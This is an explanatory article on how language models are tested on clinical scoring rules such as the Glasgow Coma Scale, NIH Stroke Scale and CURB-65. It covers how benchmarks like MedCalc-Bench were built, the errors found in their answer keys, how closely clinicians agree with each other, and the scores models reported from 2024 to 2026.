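# Testing language models on clinical scoring rules applied to patient notes

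## Clinical scoring rules and the steps needed to apply one to a note

A clinical scoring rule is a published method for turning findings about a patient into a number. Each rule has several items, such as the patient's speech or the strength of the left arm, with points for each possible finding. Doctors add up the points and compare the total with a threshold, the value at which the patient's risk category or the recommended action changes. They use the Glasgow Coma Scale to grade consciousness, the NIH Stroke Scale to grade the severity of a stroke, and CURB-65 to grade the severity of pneumonia.

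Researchers also use scoring rules to test large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A scoring rule specifies which findings count and how many points each is worth, so there is usually a correct total to check a model's answer against. Calculating that total from a patient note (free text about one patient, from a hospital or a published case report) takes several different kinds of steps. A model can recall the rule correctly and still misread the note or, having read it correctly, add up the points wrong.

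Hospitals use scoring rules partly so that staff can describe patients in the same terms. Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett described the Glasgow Coma Scale in 1974 as a way to communicate about patients with acute brain injuries, according to *What is the Glasgow Coma Scale?*, a page on the scale's official website. Forty years later, clinicians in more than 80 countries were using it. Guideline writers also use the total score to help decide which patients need a head CT scan, a breathing tube or transport by air, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, asks staff to observe a patient with a head injury every half hour until the total reaches 15. If the total later drops by one point and stays down for 30 minutes, the supervising doctor should reassess the patient urgently.

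Many clinicians do the sums with online calculators, such as those on the website MDCalc. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes these calculators as increasingly common. Besides scoring rules, they cover medical equations, which apply a formula to measurements instead of summing points.

### The Glasgow Coma Scale

The Glasgow Coma Scale has three items. The examiner records the best response that the patient gives on each.

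| Points | Eye opening | Verbal response | Motor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | Obeys commands |
| 5 | | Orientated | Localises pain |
| 4 | Spontaneous | Confused | Normal flexion (withdraws) |
| 3 | To sound | Words | Abnormal flexion |
| 2 | To pressure | Sounds | Extension |
| 1 | None | None | None |

The lowest possible total is 3, which indicates deep coma, and the highest is 15, which indicates normal consciousness. Here is a short invented note:

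*58-year-old man, fell from a ladder. Ambulance crew recorded GCS 14 at 10:20. At 10:55 he opens his eyes when the nurse calls his name. Talks in sentences but gives the wrong month and believes he is at work. Does not squeeze fingers on request. On trapezius squeeze he brings his hand up to the nurse's fingers. No seizure.*

The man opens his eyes to a voice, which earns 3 points. He talks in sentences but is wrong about time and place, so he counts as confused, which earns 4. He does not obey commands, which would earn 6 for movement, but his hand goes to the source of the pain. In *Inter‐rater Reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale Between Triage and Resuscitation Nurses* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), nurses counted a hand that moves above the collarbone as localising and an arm that bends below it as only flexing. Localising earns 5, so the total is 12.

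A common classification calls a head injury mild at 13 to 15, moderate at 9 to 12 and severe at 8 or below. The man on the ladder therefore has a moderate injury, but only just. One more point on any item would make it mild. (Band edges are a surprisingly easy place to slip. The version in *Frequently Asked Questions* has "severe" as less than 8, which leaves a total of exactly 8 in no band at all.)

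Sometimes an examiner cannot test an item, most often speech in a patient with a breathing tube. The official advice is to write "NT", for not testable, and to report no total. Writing 1 instead would produce a low total and make the patient look sicker than they are.

### The NIH Stroke Scale

The NIH Stroke Scale is longer and has more special cases. Its 15 items cover alertness, answering two questions, obeying two commands, gaze, visual fields, facial weakness, each arm, each leg, limb ataxia (uncoordinated movement), sensation, language, slurred speech, and inattention to one side of the body or of space. Each arm and leg scores up to 4 points and every other item up to 2 or 3, so totals range from 0 (no deficit) to 42. A bedside examination takes about five minutes, and researchers can also work out the total later from medical records, according to *Functional Assessment for Acute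 Stroke Trials*.

Much of the difficulty lies in the instructions that accompany the items. The current ones are in NINDS's *NIH Stroke Scale* (2024), from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. The general principle is to score what the patient does, not what the clinician thinks the patient can do. Some of the specific instructions run against what a reader might guess:

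- Ataxia counts as absent, for 0 points, in a patient who is paralysed or cannot understand the test. The examiner does not mark it as untestable.
- "UN", for untestable, is available only for a few items and reasons: amputation or joint fusion for the limbs and for ataxia, and a breathing tube or other physical barrier for slurred speech. Inattention is never untestable.
- A patient in a coma automatically gets 2 points for sensation and 3 for language.
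- A patient who cannot speak because of a breathing tube gets 1 point on the two questions, and the examiner should ask the patient to write in order to score language.

A patient with a breathing tube gets no total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale. On the NIH Stroke Scale, the same patient gets a fixed score on one item, a written test on another and an untestable code on a third. Someone who remembers the items of both scales but not the instructions will score such patients incorrectly.

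Clinicians also make scoring errors. A patient who is paralysed and understands nothing scores 0 for ataxia, so a patient with the maximum on every other item can only reach 40, and totals of 41 and 42 should not occur. Yet the records used in *Relationship of National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale to 30-Day Mortality*, an analysis of older US stroke patients, contained 14 totals of 41, 16 totals of 42, and two above the scale's maximum of 42.

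### The steps from note to decision

Applying a scoring rule to a note involves six steps. With the man who fell from the ladder, they go as follows:

1. **Choose the rule.** He has a head injury and reduced consciousness, so the Glasgow Coma Scale fits.
2. **Recall its items and points.** Movement, for instance, runs from 1 to 6, and localising pain is worth 5.
3. **Find the findings in the note.** The relevant ones are the observations from 10:55, and not the ambulance crew's earlier 14.
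4. **Map each finding to an item.** "Gives the wrong month and believes he is at work" becomes "confused", 4 points.
5. **Add up.** 3 + 4 + 5 = 12.
6. **Compare with the threshold.** 12 falls in the moderate band.

A mistake at any step usually makes the final result wrong, but not always. Ten combinations of responses add up to 12 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. A reader who gave the man 4 for eyes and 4 for movement would make two mistakes and still report the right total.

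Choosing the right rule is often hard. Wan and colleagues took published case reports in which doctors had used a calculator, cut the text off before the calculator appeared, and asked two medical trainees to pick the right one from a short list. The trainees gave the same answer on 69 of 100 questions. One was right 90% of the time and the other 69%, even though the researchers had avoided putting calculators with similar purposes, such as CURB-65 and the Pneumonia Severity Index, in the same question. When the trainees disputed official answers, their reasons included that the case gave too little information and that another option was also relevant.

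### What makes notes hard to read

Doctors word the same finding in many ways because they do not write notes as input for a scoring rule. Some of these wordings come from older versions of the rule. According to *GCS Aid*, another page on the official website, eye opening "to pressure" used to be "to pain", and "words" and "sounds" used to be "inappropriate words" and "incomprehensible sounds". A five-step motor item also stayed in use alongside the six-step one, so a bare "M5" in a note can mean either localising pain (six-step) or obeying commands (five-step).

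Negation also matters. "Follows commands" and "does not follow commands" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. *Automated Prediction of Glasgow Coma Scale Scores From Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (Fernandes, Turley and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model that estimates each patient's lowest total of the day from that day's notes. Both kinds of phrase were among the model's strongest signals. The data covered 145,897 patients in Boston-area hospitals, and the correct totals came from flowsheets, the structured tables in which staff record observations.

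The model's reported errors illustrate several problems with timing. Consciousness fluctuates, and the score in a note often did not match the lowest score in the flowsheet for the same day. Some patients had one measurement a day and others had many. A few patients deteriorated and died on a day when the only recorded total was a 15 from early in the day. In such a case, the note may describe a dying patient while the flowsheet shows full consciousness, so it is hard to argue that the flowsheet is more accurate.

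Some findings are never recorded. Fernandes and colleagues point out that Glasgow Coma Scale scores are often missing from electronic records, and their study excluded many patients from one of its two hospital sources because at least one of the scale's three items was missing. A hurried reader can easily assume that a missing item was normal, when it may not have been.

Notes can also contradict themselves. *Reliability of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Stroke Scale* (Cummock, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a note with "Right arm flaccid" in the free text but a right arm score of 0, which means no weakness.

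### Language models, prompts and chain of thought

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers train it on very large collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. In tests on scoring rules, the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, contains the note, a question about it, and sometimes the text of the rule.

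Many researchers also ask for a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning written before the answer. Wan and colleagues, for example, told models to give an explanation and then an answer. Writing out the steps tends to help with multi-step problems and gives researchers something to inspect, although the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The explanations that Wan and colleagues read again showed errors about time. Those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sometimes relied on the assumption that a patient who already had an organ failure score did not need another, even though these patients' condition changes by the hour.

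### How well clinicians agree with each other

Researchers need an answer key to mark a model's total as wrong. If the key is based on clinicians' own scores, another clinician might have given a different score.

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would produce by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ the share to expect from chance, then

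$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two raters who agree 90% of the time, when chance alone would produce 80% agreement, have a kappa of 0.5. Researchers conventionally call values above 0.6 substantial. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more. With the common quadratic weights, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one. Some studies instead report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients rather than from the raters. Its maximum is also 1.

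The Glasgow Coma Scale does well by these measures. *Frequently Asked Questions* summarizes a systematic review of 52 studies, in which kappa exceeded 0.6 in 89% of findings for the eye item, 88% for the verbal item, 94% for the motor item and 77% for the total score.

But raters can reach a high kappa while often giving slightly different scores. Zhang and colleagues had 71 emergency nurses at a Chinese trauma centre complete 19 hours of training and pass a demanding certification. Pairs of nurses then scored 875 patients independently, no more than five minutes apart. The weighted kappa for the total was a nearly perfect 0.96, but the two totals were identical in only 65.3% of patients and within one point in 89.8%. Agreement was weakest on the motor item, with identical scores in 75.1%. The odds of a match were about a fifth as high in patients with a brain injury as in other patients.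 Conditions were also favourable, since the researchers had excluded patients with breathing tubes, sedation, recent alcohol use or dementia. *Validation to Brazilian Portuguese of the coma recovery scale-revised* reports the same pattern in a much smaller Brazilian sample, with identical totals in 56.7% of patients and an intraclass correlation of 0.92.

Agreement on the NIH Stroke Scale is similar or somewhat worse, as expected for a longer scale. *National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS) scoring inconsistencies* (Comer, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared the first scores that neurologists and emergency nurses gave 438 patients in routine care. The two scores differed by at least two points in 34.7% of cases, which can be enough to change the category, for example from a minor stroke (a score of 4) to a moderate one (a score of 6). The share was 41.9% among patients with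 aphasia, a loss of language, and about 27% among the rest. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in the patient, since up to an hour could pass between the two scores.

Cummock and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using certified raters on both sides and 129 patients. The intraclass correlation was 0.95, yet individual totals still differed by as much as five points, even though the researchers had removed ten patients whose scores contained documentation errors, including the flaccid arm case. *Interrater Agreement on National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale*, a Norwegian study of paramedics and stroke physicians, set three points in advance as an acceptable difference.

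Raters can also agree more closely on a total score than on the items that make it up. In *Role for Telemedicine in Acute Stroke* (Shafqat, 1999), one neurologist examined patients at the bedside and another examined them over a video link. Their total scores correlated at 0.97, but their agreement on ataxia and on obeying commands was poor.

There is little sign that more training fixes this. *The Effect of Training and Certification for the NIHSS and the mRS* (MacLean, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of training or certification on the NIH Stroke Scale. Two found better accuracy, one found a trivially lower error rate, and 19 found no benefit for accuracy or reliability. The evidence for or against a benefit is weak, since ten of the 23 studies in the full review were only conference abstracts.

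These figures imply a limit on how often a model should match an answer key made up of bedside scores. If two certified nurses give the same Glasgow total in about two thirds of patients, a model that matches one nurse's totals two thirds of the time may be doing as well as the other nurse, and a much higher match rate would need explaining. Agreement within a point or two is a fairer standard for such a key, except near a threshold, where one point can change the decision.

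Not every answer key is this uncertain. When two people each examine the patient, as the nurses at the Chinese trauma centre did, they may disagree partly because each saw or provoked different responses. Two people reading a written note have the same findings in front of them. Careful readers of the ladder note should both score it 12, because the note records what the man did and the rule determines how to score it. Problems arise when the key is not derived from the same text that the model reads. Given the note with the flaccid right arm, a model that followed the free text would award 3 or 4 points for that arm, and its answer would be marked wrong against a key copied from the recorded score.

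## How a scoring rule becomes a question with a checkable answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. To build one around scoring rules, researchers must find patient notes that contain enough of the findings each rule uses, then work out each answer from the same text the model will read. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt, and much later work on clinical calculation either uses its questions or tries to improve on them.

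### Building MedCalc-Bench

Khandekar and colleagues chose 55 calculators from the "popular" list on MDCalc. Nineteen are scoring rules, which the paper calls rule-based, and 36 are equation-based, such as the formulas that estimate kidney function from a blood test. The researchers also pooled more than 180,000 public patient notes into a collection called Open-Patients. About 167,000 are patient summaries from published case reports, nearly all the rest are vignettes from medical exam questions, and only 30 come from hospital records.

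Matching notes to calculators and working out the answers took five steps:

1. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, searched every note for 32 common findings, such as heart rate or a history of stroke. For each calculator, the researchers kept the notes with at least one relevant finding.
2. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the calculator suited the patient. For CURB-65, for example, the patient should have pneumonia.
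3. GPT-4, a stronger model, extracted the value of every input. A note stayed in only if it gave all the numerical inputs and at least half of the inputs overall.
4. Medical professionals checked the extracted values and corrected them.
5. A program written for each calculator turned the values into a final answer and a step-by-step explanation.

The human check was necessary. In the paper's demonstration of the first step, GPT-3.5 recorded a bilirubin of "0.34 centimeters", which was the thickness of the gallbladder wall. It also recorded the patient's heart rate, 110, as the systolic blood pressure, which the note doesn't give. Mistakes in this step only affect which notes reach the shortlist. The same kind of mistake in the third step goes into the answer key unless a reviewer catches it, and later audits found that reviewers had missed some.

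Only 34 of the 55 calculators had usable notes, so the team had to produce notes for the other 21. According to the paper's supplement, the team used templates to generate notes for 11 equations, and clinicians wrote notes for 10 scoring rules. The main text swaps these two numbers, but the supplement lists the 11 equations by name. The benchmark has 1,047 questions, with at most 20 per calculator. Only 380 concern scoring rules, and by the supplement's count, more than half of those use notes that clinicians wrote for the test. All 20 questions on the Glasgow Coma Scale use such notes.

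Each clinician received a spreadsheet with a value for every input and wrote a note to fit those values. They had to describe findings instead of naming them. For instance, they might convey mild liver disease by mentioning fatigue and raised liver enzymes. They could leave out some yes/no findings, and they had to add irrelevant details for the model to ignore.

This method makes the answer certain only if the note matches the spreadsheet, and the sample note in the instructions does not seem to. The note is for a rule that estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung. The spreadsheet records no signs of a clot in the patient's leg, but the note describes a swollen, tender and warm left calf. A careful reader would score this patient 3 points higher than the spreadsheet implies.

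Using a program for the last step rules out arithmetic errors, but any mistake in the program affects every question it generates. For example, the code that Khandekar and colleagues print for a gastrointestinal bleeding score has no branch for a man whose haemoglobin is exactly 12 g/dL. He gets no points for anaemia, although men just above and just below 12 do.

### Marking rules and missing findings

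MedCalc-Bench marks only the final answer. For scoring rules and dates, the model's answer has to match the key exactly. For other equations, it has to be within 5%, since rounding along the way can change a decimal result slightly. However, an answer within 5% of the key can still fall on the other side of a clinical threshold. An estimated kidney function of 58 would pass against a key of 60, a common cut-off for adjusting drug doses.

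Exact matching is much harder to satisfy for a long scoring rule than for a short one. The benchmark's rule-based calculators have between 3 inputs (the Glasgow Coma Scale) and 31 (the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots). Suppose a model gets each input right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Ignoring errors that happen to cancel, it gets all $n$ inputs right, and therefore the total, with probability

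$$P(\text{total correct}) = p^n$$

At $p = 0.98$, that is 94% for the Glasgow Coma Scale and 53% for the Caprini score. Two models may therefore be equally good at reading individual findings but score very differently, if one was tested on a benchmark with longer rules.

A model can also lose marks for the format of a correct answer. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 30 medical benchmarks, including MedCalc-Bench. In early trials of the multiple-choice benchmarks, their marking program rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. The researchers rewrote the program to accept more formats.

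A bigger problem arises when the note doesn't mention a finding that the rule needs. In MedCalc-Bench, the note must include every number a calculator needs, but it can omit a yes/no finding, and the program then assumes that the patient doesn't have it. One of Khandekar and colleagues' example notes describes a 70-year-old man with pneumonia, low blood pressure and high blood urea. His age, blood pressure and urea give him 3 points on CURB-65. Confusion would add a fourth, but the note doesn't mention whether he was confused. The benchmark's convention makes his total 3, although from the note alone it could be 3 or 4. Both totals put him in the highest-risk category, so a question about his category has a definite answer, unlike one about his total.

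Often the category is uncertain too. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, examined 584 case reports for five calculators from MedCalc-Bench's training set and found that only 52% contained enough information to determine the category. The share was 90% for a rule used to rule out clots in the lung but 13% for HEART, a score for chest pain. These figures depend on how well a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the findings, but the overall figure was similar, at 47%, with a second model.

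### A stroke examination as a set of questions

The NIH Stroke Scale is not among MedCalc-Bench's calculators, but it illustrates well how one examination can produce several kinds of question. Here is another invented note:

*74-year-old woman, seen at 09:40. Slurred speech and weak right arm since 08:15. Alert. Gives the month and her age correctly. Asked to open and close her eyes, she puts out her tongue; gets it right when asked again. Grips and releases with the left hand at the first request. Eye movements and visual fields full. Right side of the mouth lags slightly when she smiles. Right arm drifts within 10 seconds but stays off the bed. Right leg falls to the bed within 5 seconds despite some effort, unchanged since a stroke in 2021. Left arm and leg hold steady. Finger-nose and heel-shin tests slow on the right, in keeping with the weakness; accurate on the left. Feels pinprick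 equally on both sides. Names objects and describes the picture without errors. Speech slurred but easy to understand. Notices touch and movement on both sides at once.*

The answer key lists every item, with the evidence for it:

| Item | Evidence in the note | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Alertness | Alert | 0 |
| Two questions | Month and age correct | 0 |
| Two commands | Eye command wrong at first attempt, hand command right | 1 |
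| Gaze | Full eye movements | 0 |
| Visual fields | Full | 0 |
| Facial weakness | Slight lag when smiling | 1 |
| Left arm | Holds steady | 0 |
| Right arm | Drifts but stays off the bed | 1 |
| Left leg | Holds steady | 0 |
| Right leg | Falls to the bed despite some effort | 2 |
| Limb ataxia | Slow on the right because of weakness | 0 |
| Sensation | Equal on both sides | 0 |
| Language | No errors | 0 |
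| Slurred speech | Slurred but easy to understand | 1 |
| Inattention | Notices both sides at once | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

Most of these rows are straightforward, but three depend on instructions that are easy to forget. NINDS counts only the first attempt at a command, so the woman gets no credit for her second try. NINDS also scores ataxia only when it is out of proportion to weakness, and here the weakness explains the slow movements. The leg weakness dates from 2021, but Stroke Manual, an online reference, advises scoring old deficits too, except for loss of sensation.

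The most obvious question is what the woman scores in total, and the answer is 6. To get there reliably, a model needs to recall all 15 items, read the note correctly and add up the points. A wrong total doesn't show which step failed. A model that answers 4 may have left out the old leg weakness, or it may have missed the facial weakness and the slurred speech.

A question can ask for a single item, such as "How many points does she get for following commands?" The answer is 1. A model that answers 0 has probably ignored the rule about first attempts, so the question isolates one step quite well. But it covers only one of the scale's 15 items, and with three possible answers a random guess is right a third of the time. Asking about all the items does not solve the guessing problem, because most findings in most patients are normal. A model that answered 0 to everything would get 10 of this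 woman's 15 items right. It is therefore better to report results separately for the abnormal items, or to use kappa, which corrects for chance.

**Asking about a threshold.** Vera Health's *NIH Stroke Score*, a web page for clinicians, labels a total of 0 to 5 mild, 6 to 14 moderate and 15 or more severe. Other versions use different cut-offs, so the question should state its own, such as "Is the total 6 or more?" The woman's total is exactly 6, so the answer is yes. This kind of question is the closest to a clinical decision, but it misses many scoring errors. A model that gave her 12 points would also answer yes. If the cut-off were 15, a model could score her eight points too high and still correctly answer no.

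A model can score some items poorly and still usually put patients in the right category. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 for automated LUTS scoring* had the two models fill in questionnaires on urinary symptoms from clinicians' descriptions of patients. On one questionnaire, the weighted kappa for ChatGPT-5.1 ranged from a very weak 0.14 to 0.69 depending on the item, but both models were highly accurate at telling whether patients had clinically significant symptoms. This may be good enough for a clinic that only needs the category, but it isn't for one that wants to track a single symptom over time.

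Someone could edit the note so that the right answer to "Is the total 6 or more?" is that it cannot be determined. One way is to remove both mentions of slurred speech. The other items add up to 5, so without those mentions the total could be 5, 6 or 7, and the model should abstain. If only the sentence near the end of the note is deleted, the answer is still yes, because the opening mentions slurred speech since 08:15, which implies at least 1 more point.

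If the cut-off is 15, the same edited note gives a definite answer of no, because the missing item for slurred speech can add at most 2 points. A model that abstains whenever an item is missing would get this question wrong, and a model that never abstains would be wrong at the cut-off of 6. Researchers need both kinds of question to tell whether a model checks if the missing item matters. Under MedCalc-Bench's convention, the answer key for the edited note would instead be 5, a mild stroke, and abstaining would count as an error.

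### What a matching total hides

Two mistakes can cancel and leave the total correct, as with the man on the ladder, and this can happen in more ways on a longer scale. A model that gives the woman credit for following the eye command at the second attempt, and counts her slow right arm as ataxia, still gives the correct total of 6. Item scores on the NIH Stroke Scale can add up to 6 in 33,481 ways, although many of them would make no clinical sense.

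A correct total can also come from poor reasoning about a single item. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) present a CURB-65 answer from their trained model as an example of strong multi-step reasoning. The prompt gave the patient's blood urea nitrogen as above 19 mg/dL, the rule's cut-off. The model put the cut-off at 20, wrote that the patient might not meet it, and awarded the point anyway. Its total of 3 was correct, so an exact-match test would give the answer full marks.

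Step-by-step grading would catch both problems. MedCalc-Bench already has some of the necessary data, because its answer key stores every input value along with the final answer. Most questions in *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), a method for training models to reason about cause and effect, require the model to predict every variable that the system computes, not just the one of interest, because it could guess a single value correctly. For the stroke scale, that would mean asking for all 15 items and the total together. A reader who disagrees with the key on one debatable item would then fail the whole question, so it makes sense to report the share of correct items as well.

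Another option is to mark an answer by how far off it is. *Automated extraction of stroke severity from unstructured electronic health records* describes a system, older in design than today's chatbots, that estimated stroke scale totals from hospital notes. Its root mean squared error, a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors, was 3.13 points on one hospital's patients and 2.01 on a second dataset. This measure suits an answer key made up of bedside scores, but it does not show how many errors cross a threshold.

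### Generating questions automatically

MedCalc-Bench has only 1,047 questions because, according to Khandekar and colleagues, checking each one by hand is slow. Mao and colleagues instead generate questions with a program, MedCalc-Env, which covers 709 calculators (629 formulas and 80 scales). The program picks a calculator at random and then picks a value for each input. For a scale, it chooses one of the listed options for each item and adds up the points. The answer is known from the start, and the program can produce as many new questions as needed. Some prompts include the rule, and others require the model to recall it. The test questions came from the same program and were then checked manually.

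This approach leaves out much of the work of applying a rule to a patient note. The CURB-65 prompt, for example, lists "Age: <65 years" and "Impaired Consciousness: Yes", so the model does not have to find anything in a note or decide whether a patient who gives the wrong month counts as confused. MedCalc-Eval mostly tests whether a model can recall the rule and add up the points. Mao and colleagues list realistic free-text descriptions as future work.

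Random values also produce impossible patients. One printed example has a blood sodium of 1793.74 mEq/L, more than ten times the normal level. The morphine conversion questions in MedCalc-Bench come from a template too, and one of Khandekar and colleagues' samples has a patient taking 30 mg of fentanyl, a drug doctors prescribe in micrograms. These questions are still fair tests of arithmetic, but the benchmark would mark a model wrong for questioning the sodium value instead of answering, even though a clinician would want it to do so.

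Marking is also strict. Mao and colleagues describe a 1% tolerance for formulas during training, but the code in their paper compares the answer with the key as text, so an answer of "3 points" would fail against a key of "3".

A generator can also produce questions whose answers no one could easily look up. Once a rule is written as a program, changing one input answers a what-if question, such as what the woman's total would be if her right leg had held steady (4). Astorga and colleagues wanted to answer such questions about cause-and-effect systems in general, and used the NIH Stroke Scale to test whether a model can write the program itself. They had GPT-5 produce a reference version and checked it by hand. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, matched the structure of the reference in 52 of 100 attempts when it built the program one item at a time, and in 20 of 100 when it wrote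 the whole program at once. Generated answer keys therefore need checking too, at least when a small model writes the code.

Vera Zúñiga combines random values with realistic text. A program creates a fact sheet for each of 1,200 invented emergency patients, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, turns the sheet into a note. The program plants traps: negated findings, results in unusual units, values from an earlier visit, readings replaced by later ones, and illnesses suggested only by a medication. Automatic checks and a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, then compare every note with its fact sheet. Only 22 notes needed a second attempt. Such a check might well have caught the swollen calf.

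### Where the NIH Stroke Scale appears

The NIH Stroke Scale is widely used in hospitals but largely missing from public benchmarks of clinical calculation. MedCalc-Bench does not include it. MedCalc-Eval has six neurological scales, but Mao and colleagues do not name them. CauSim includes the scale, without patient notes, as a program that adds up the items and omits any that are untestable.

*National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS) Annotations for the MIMIC-III Database* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is the closest public resource, though it predates the current generation of models. It contains annotated real discharge summaries for 312 stroke patients from an American intensive care database, with 2,929 mentions of the scale or its items and 2,733 links between a mention and its score. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.90 before they divided up the work. Anyone who completes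 a training course and signs a data agreement can use the collection.

The task in this dataset is to find scores that a clinician has already written down, for instance by linking "NIHSS" to "22". This is useful for research on old records, and harder than it sounds because doctors write scores in many ways. But a model could do it perfectly without knowing how many points a drifting arm scores. None of these resources tests whether a model can read a description of an examination and score it item by item, as the worked example requires.

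### Case reports or written notes

Case reports are useful because doctors wrote them about real patients, with no scoring rule in mind. They contain the synonyms, irrelevant results and repeated measurements that make extraction difficult. One report in Open-Patients describes a man who visited an emergency department three times and had a different temperature each time. Khandekar and colleagues ask for the values from the first day of admission, but acknowledge that these can be hard to determine.

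Still, case reports differ from hospital notes because their writers know how the case ended and usually include the diagnosis. One MedCalc-Bench question requires the PERC score, which helps doctors decide whether a patient needs tests for a clot in the lung, but the note already describes a scan that found one. No doctor would calculate the score at that point. Case reports also tend to describe unusual patients, and because they are public, a model may have been trained on them.

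Vignettes written for a test avoid these problems. The writer can include every item, set the total exactly at a threshold, or change only one finding, so vignettes are better for finding out why a model fails. But they are cleaner than real notes, so they are likely to overstate how well a model would do on real ones. Notes written by a model may also be easier for related models to read. In a small comparison, Vera Zúñiga estimated this advantage at 3.2 percentage points for a Claude model reading Claude's notes, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4.

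## Benchmark scores since 2024 and the errors found in the answer keys

Khandekar and colleagues published MedCalc-Bench in 2024. GPT-4's final answer matched the answer key on 20.8% of the questions when it answered directly, 37.9% when it wrote a chain of thought first, and 50.9% when the prompt also contained a worked example. It did worse on risk and severity scores than on physical measurements such as body mass index.

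By 2026, the best reported scores were above 86%. Part of the rise came from better models. Much of the rest came from tools, such as running Python code, and from changes to the answer key, which contained many mistakes.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) collects the scores published up to early 2026. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) report two higher scores, their own and one from Anthropic, in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. "Verified" in the table refers to a corrected version of the benchmark with 1,100 test questions instead of 1,047. One of the original authors has been releasing it in stages since December 2025.

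| Date | Model | Tools | Answer key | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4, direct answer | None | Original | 20.8% | Khandekar and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4, chain of thought | None | Original | 37.9% | Khandekar and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4, worked example | None | Original | 50.9% | Khandekar and colleagues |
| By early 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (MedHELM leaderboard) | None | Verified | 34.8% | Krohn-Grimberghe |
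| By early 2026 | DeepSeek-R1, listed as further trained | None listed | Original | 73.95% | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Python | Probably original | 61.3% | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Python | Verified | 86.24% | Zhong and colleagues |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.5 with Qwen3-8B | Generated calculators | Verified v1.0.7 | 86.73% | Zhong and colleagues |

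The October 2026 system divided the work between two models. GPT-5.5 wrote a small program for each of the 55 calculators from web descriptions of the rule, tested it on eight practice questions, and revised it if it gave wrong answers. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for this job, then read each patient note and passed the findings to the program. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the system's half-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too small to be meaningful.

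In their tests, Qwen3-8B's score depended heavily on the prompt. Without the programs or the extra training, it scored 14% answering directly, 32% with a chain of thought and 63% with a worked example. GPT-4's scores had risen in the same order across these three kinds of prompt two years earlier.

This helps to explain why DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score only 34.8% in the table's MedHELM row, though both are stronger models than GPT-4. MedHELM, a Stanford collection of medical tests, includes no worked example in its prompt, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4's 37.9% or 20.8%, not its 50.9%. The score also depends on other details of the set-up. Another research group got 48.1% from DeepSeek-R1, also without an example.

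The 73.95% score is doubtful. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes it to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers during training, and cites a paper on MedCalc-R1. He attributes o1-mini's 67.84% to the same training, but o1-mini is a closed OpenAI model that outside researchers could hardly have trained this way. MedCalc-R1 itself, a small model, is listed at only 51.34%. The two higher figures may be scores of models that the paper did not train but used for comparison. Such a mix-up is plausible because Krohn-Grimberghe compiled the list with the help of several AI research tools. Other small models trained by reinforcement learning on the original benchmark scored between 52% and 58%.

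### Tools and versions

It isn't always clear whether a model used tools. Krohn-Grimberghe ran two models from the Chinese company Zhipu with the standard prompt. The older one, GLM-4.6V, scored 51.9%, while its successor, GLM-4.7, scored 36.0%. Both had access to Python, though the prompt didn't mention it. The older model probably scored higher because it used Python for some of the arithmetic.

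Warner and colleagues found an average score of 43.9% on MedCalc-Bench without tools, and also tested some of their models with a calculator and a Python interpreter. With these tools, several models improved a lot and others got worse. GLM-4.7 got 219 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without tools, almost half of them because its answer was no longer in a readable format. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had only 44 such errors, but in 13 of them the tool returned the correct result and the model submitted something else.

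The version of the benchmark can matter more than the model. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, ran two Claude models on the original benchmark and on version 1.2, an update from November 2025, with the same prompt and tools both times:

| Model | Anthropic's published score | Original version | Version 1.2 |
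|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic did not say which version of the benchmark it used. Its figures are closer to the results on the original version, so the 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same announcement, is probably also a score on the original.

Claude Sonnet may have improved by about 6 points between versions 4.5 and 4.6, although Anthropic's own figures differ by 32 points. The smaller estimate is based on Sonnet 4.5's score of 80.5% on version 1.2 of the benchmark, which seems to be about as hard as Verified.

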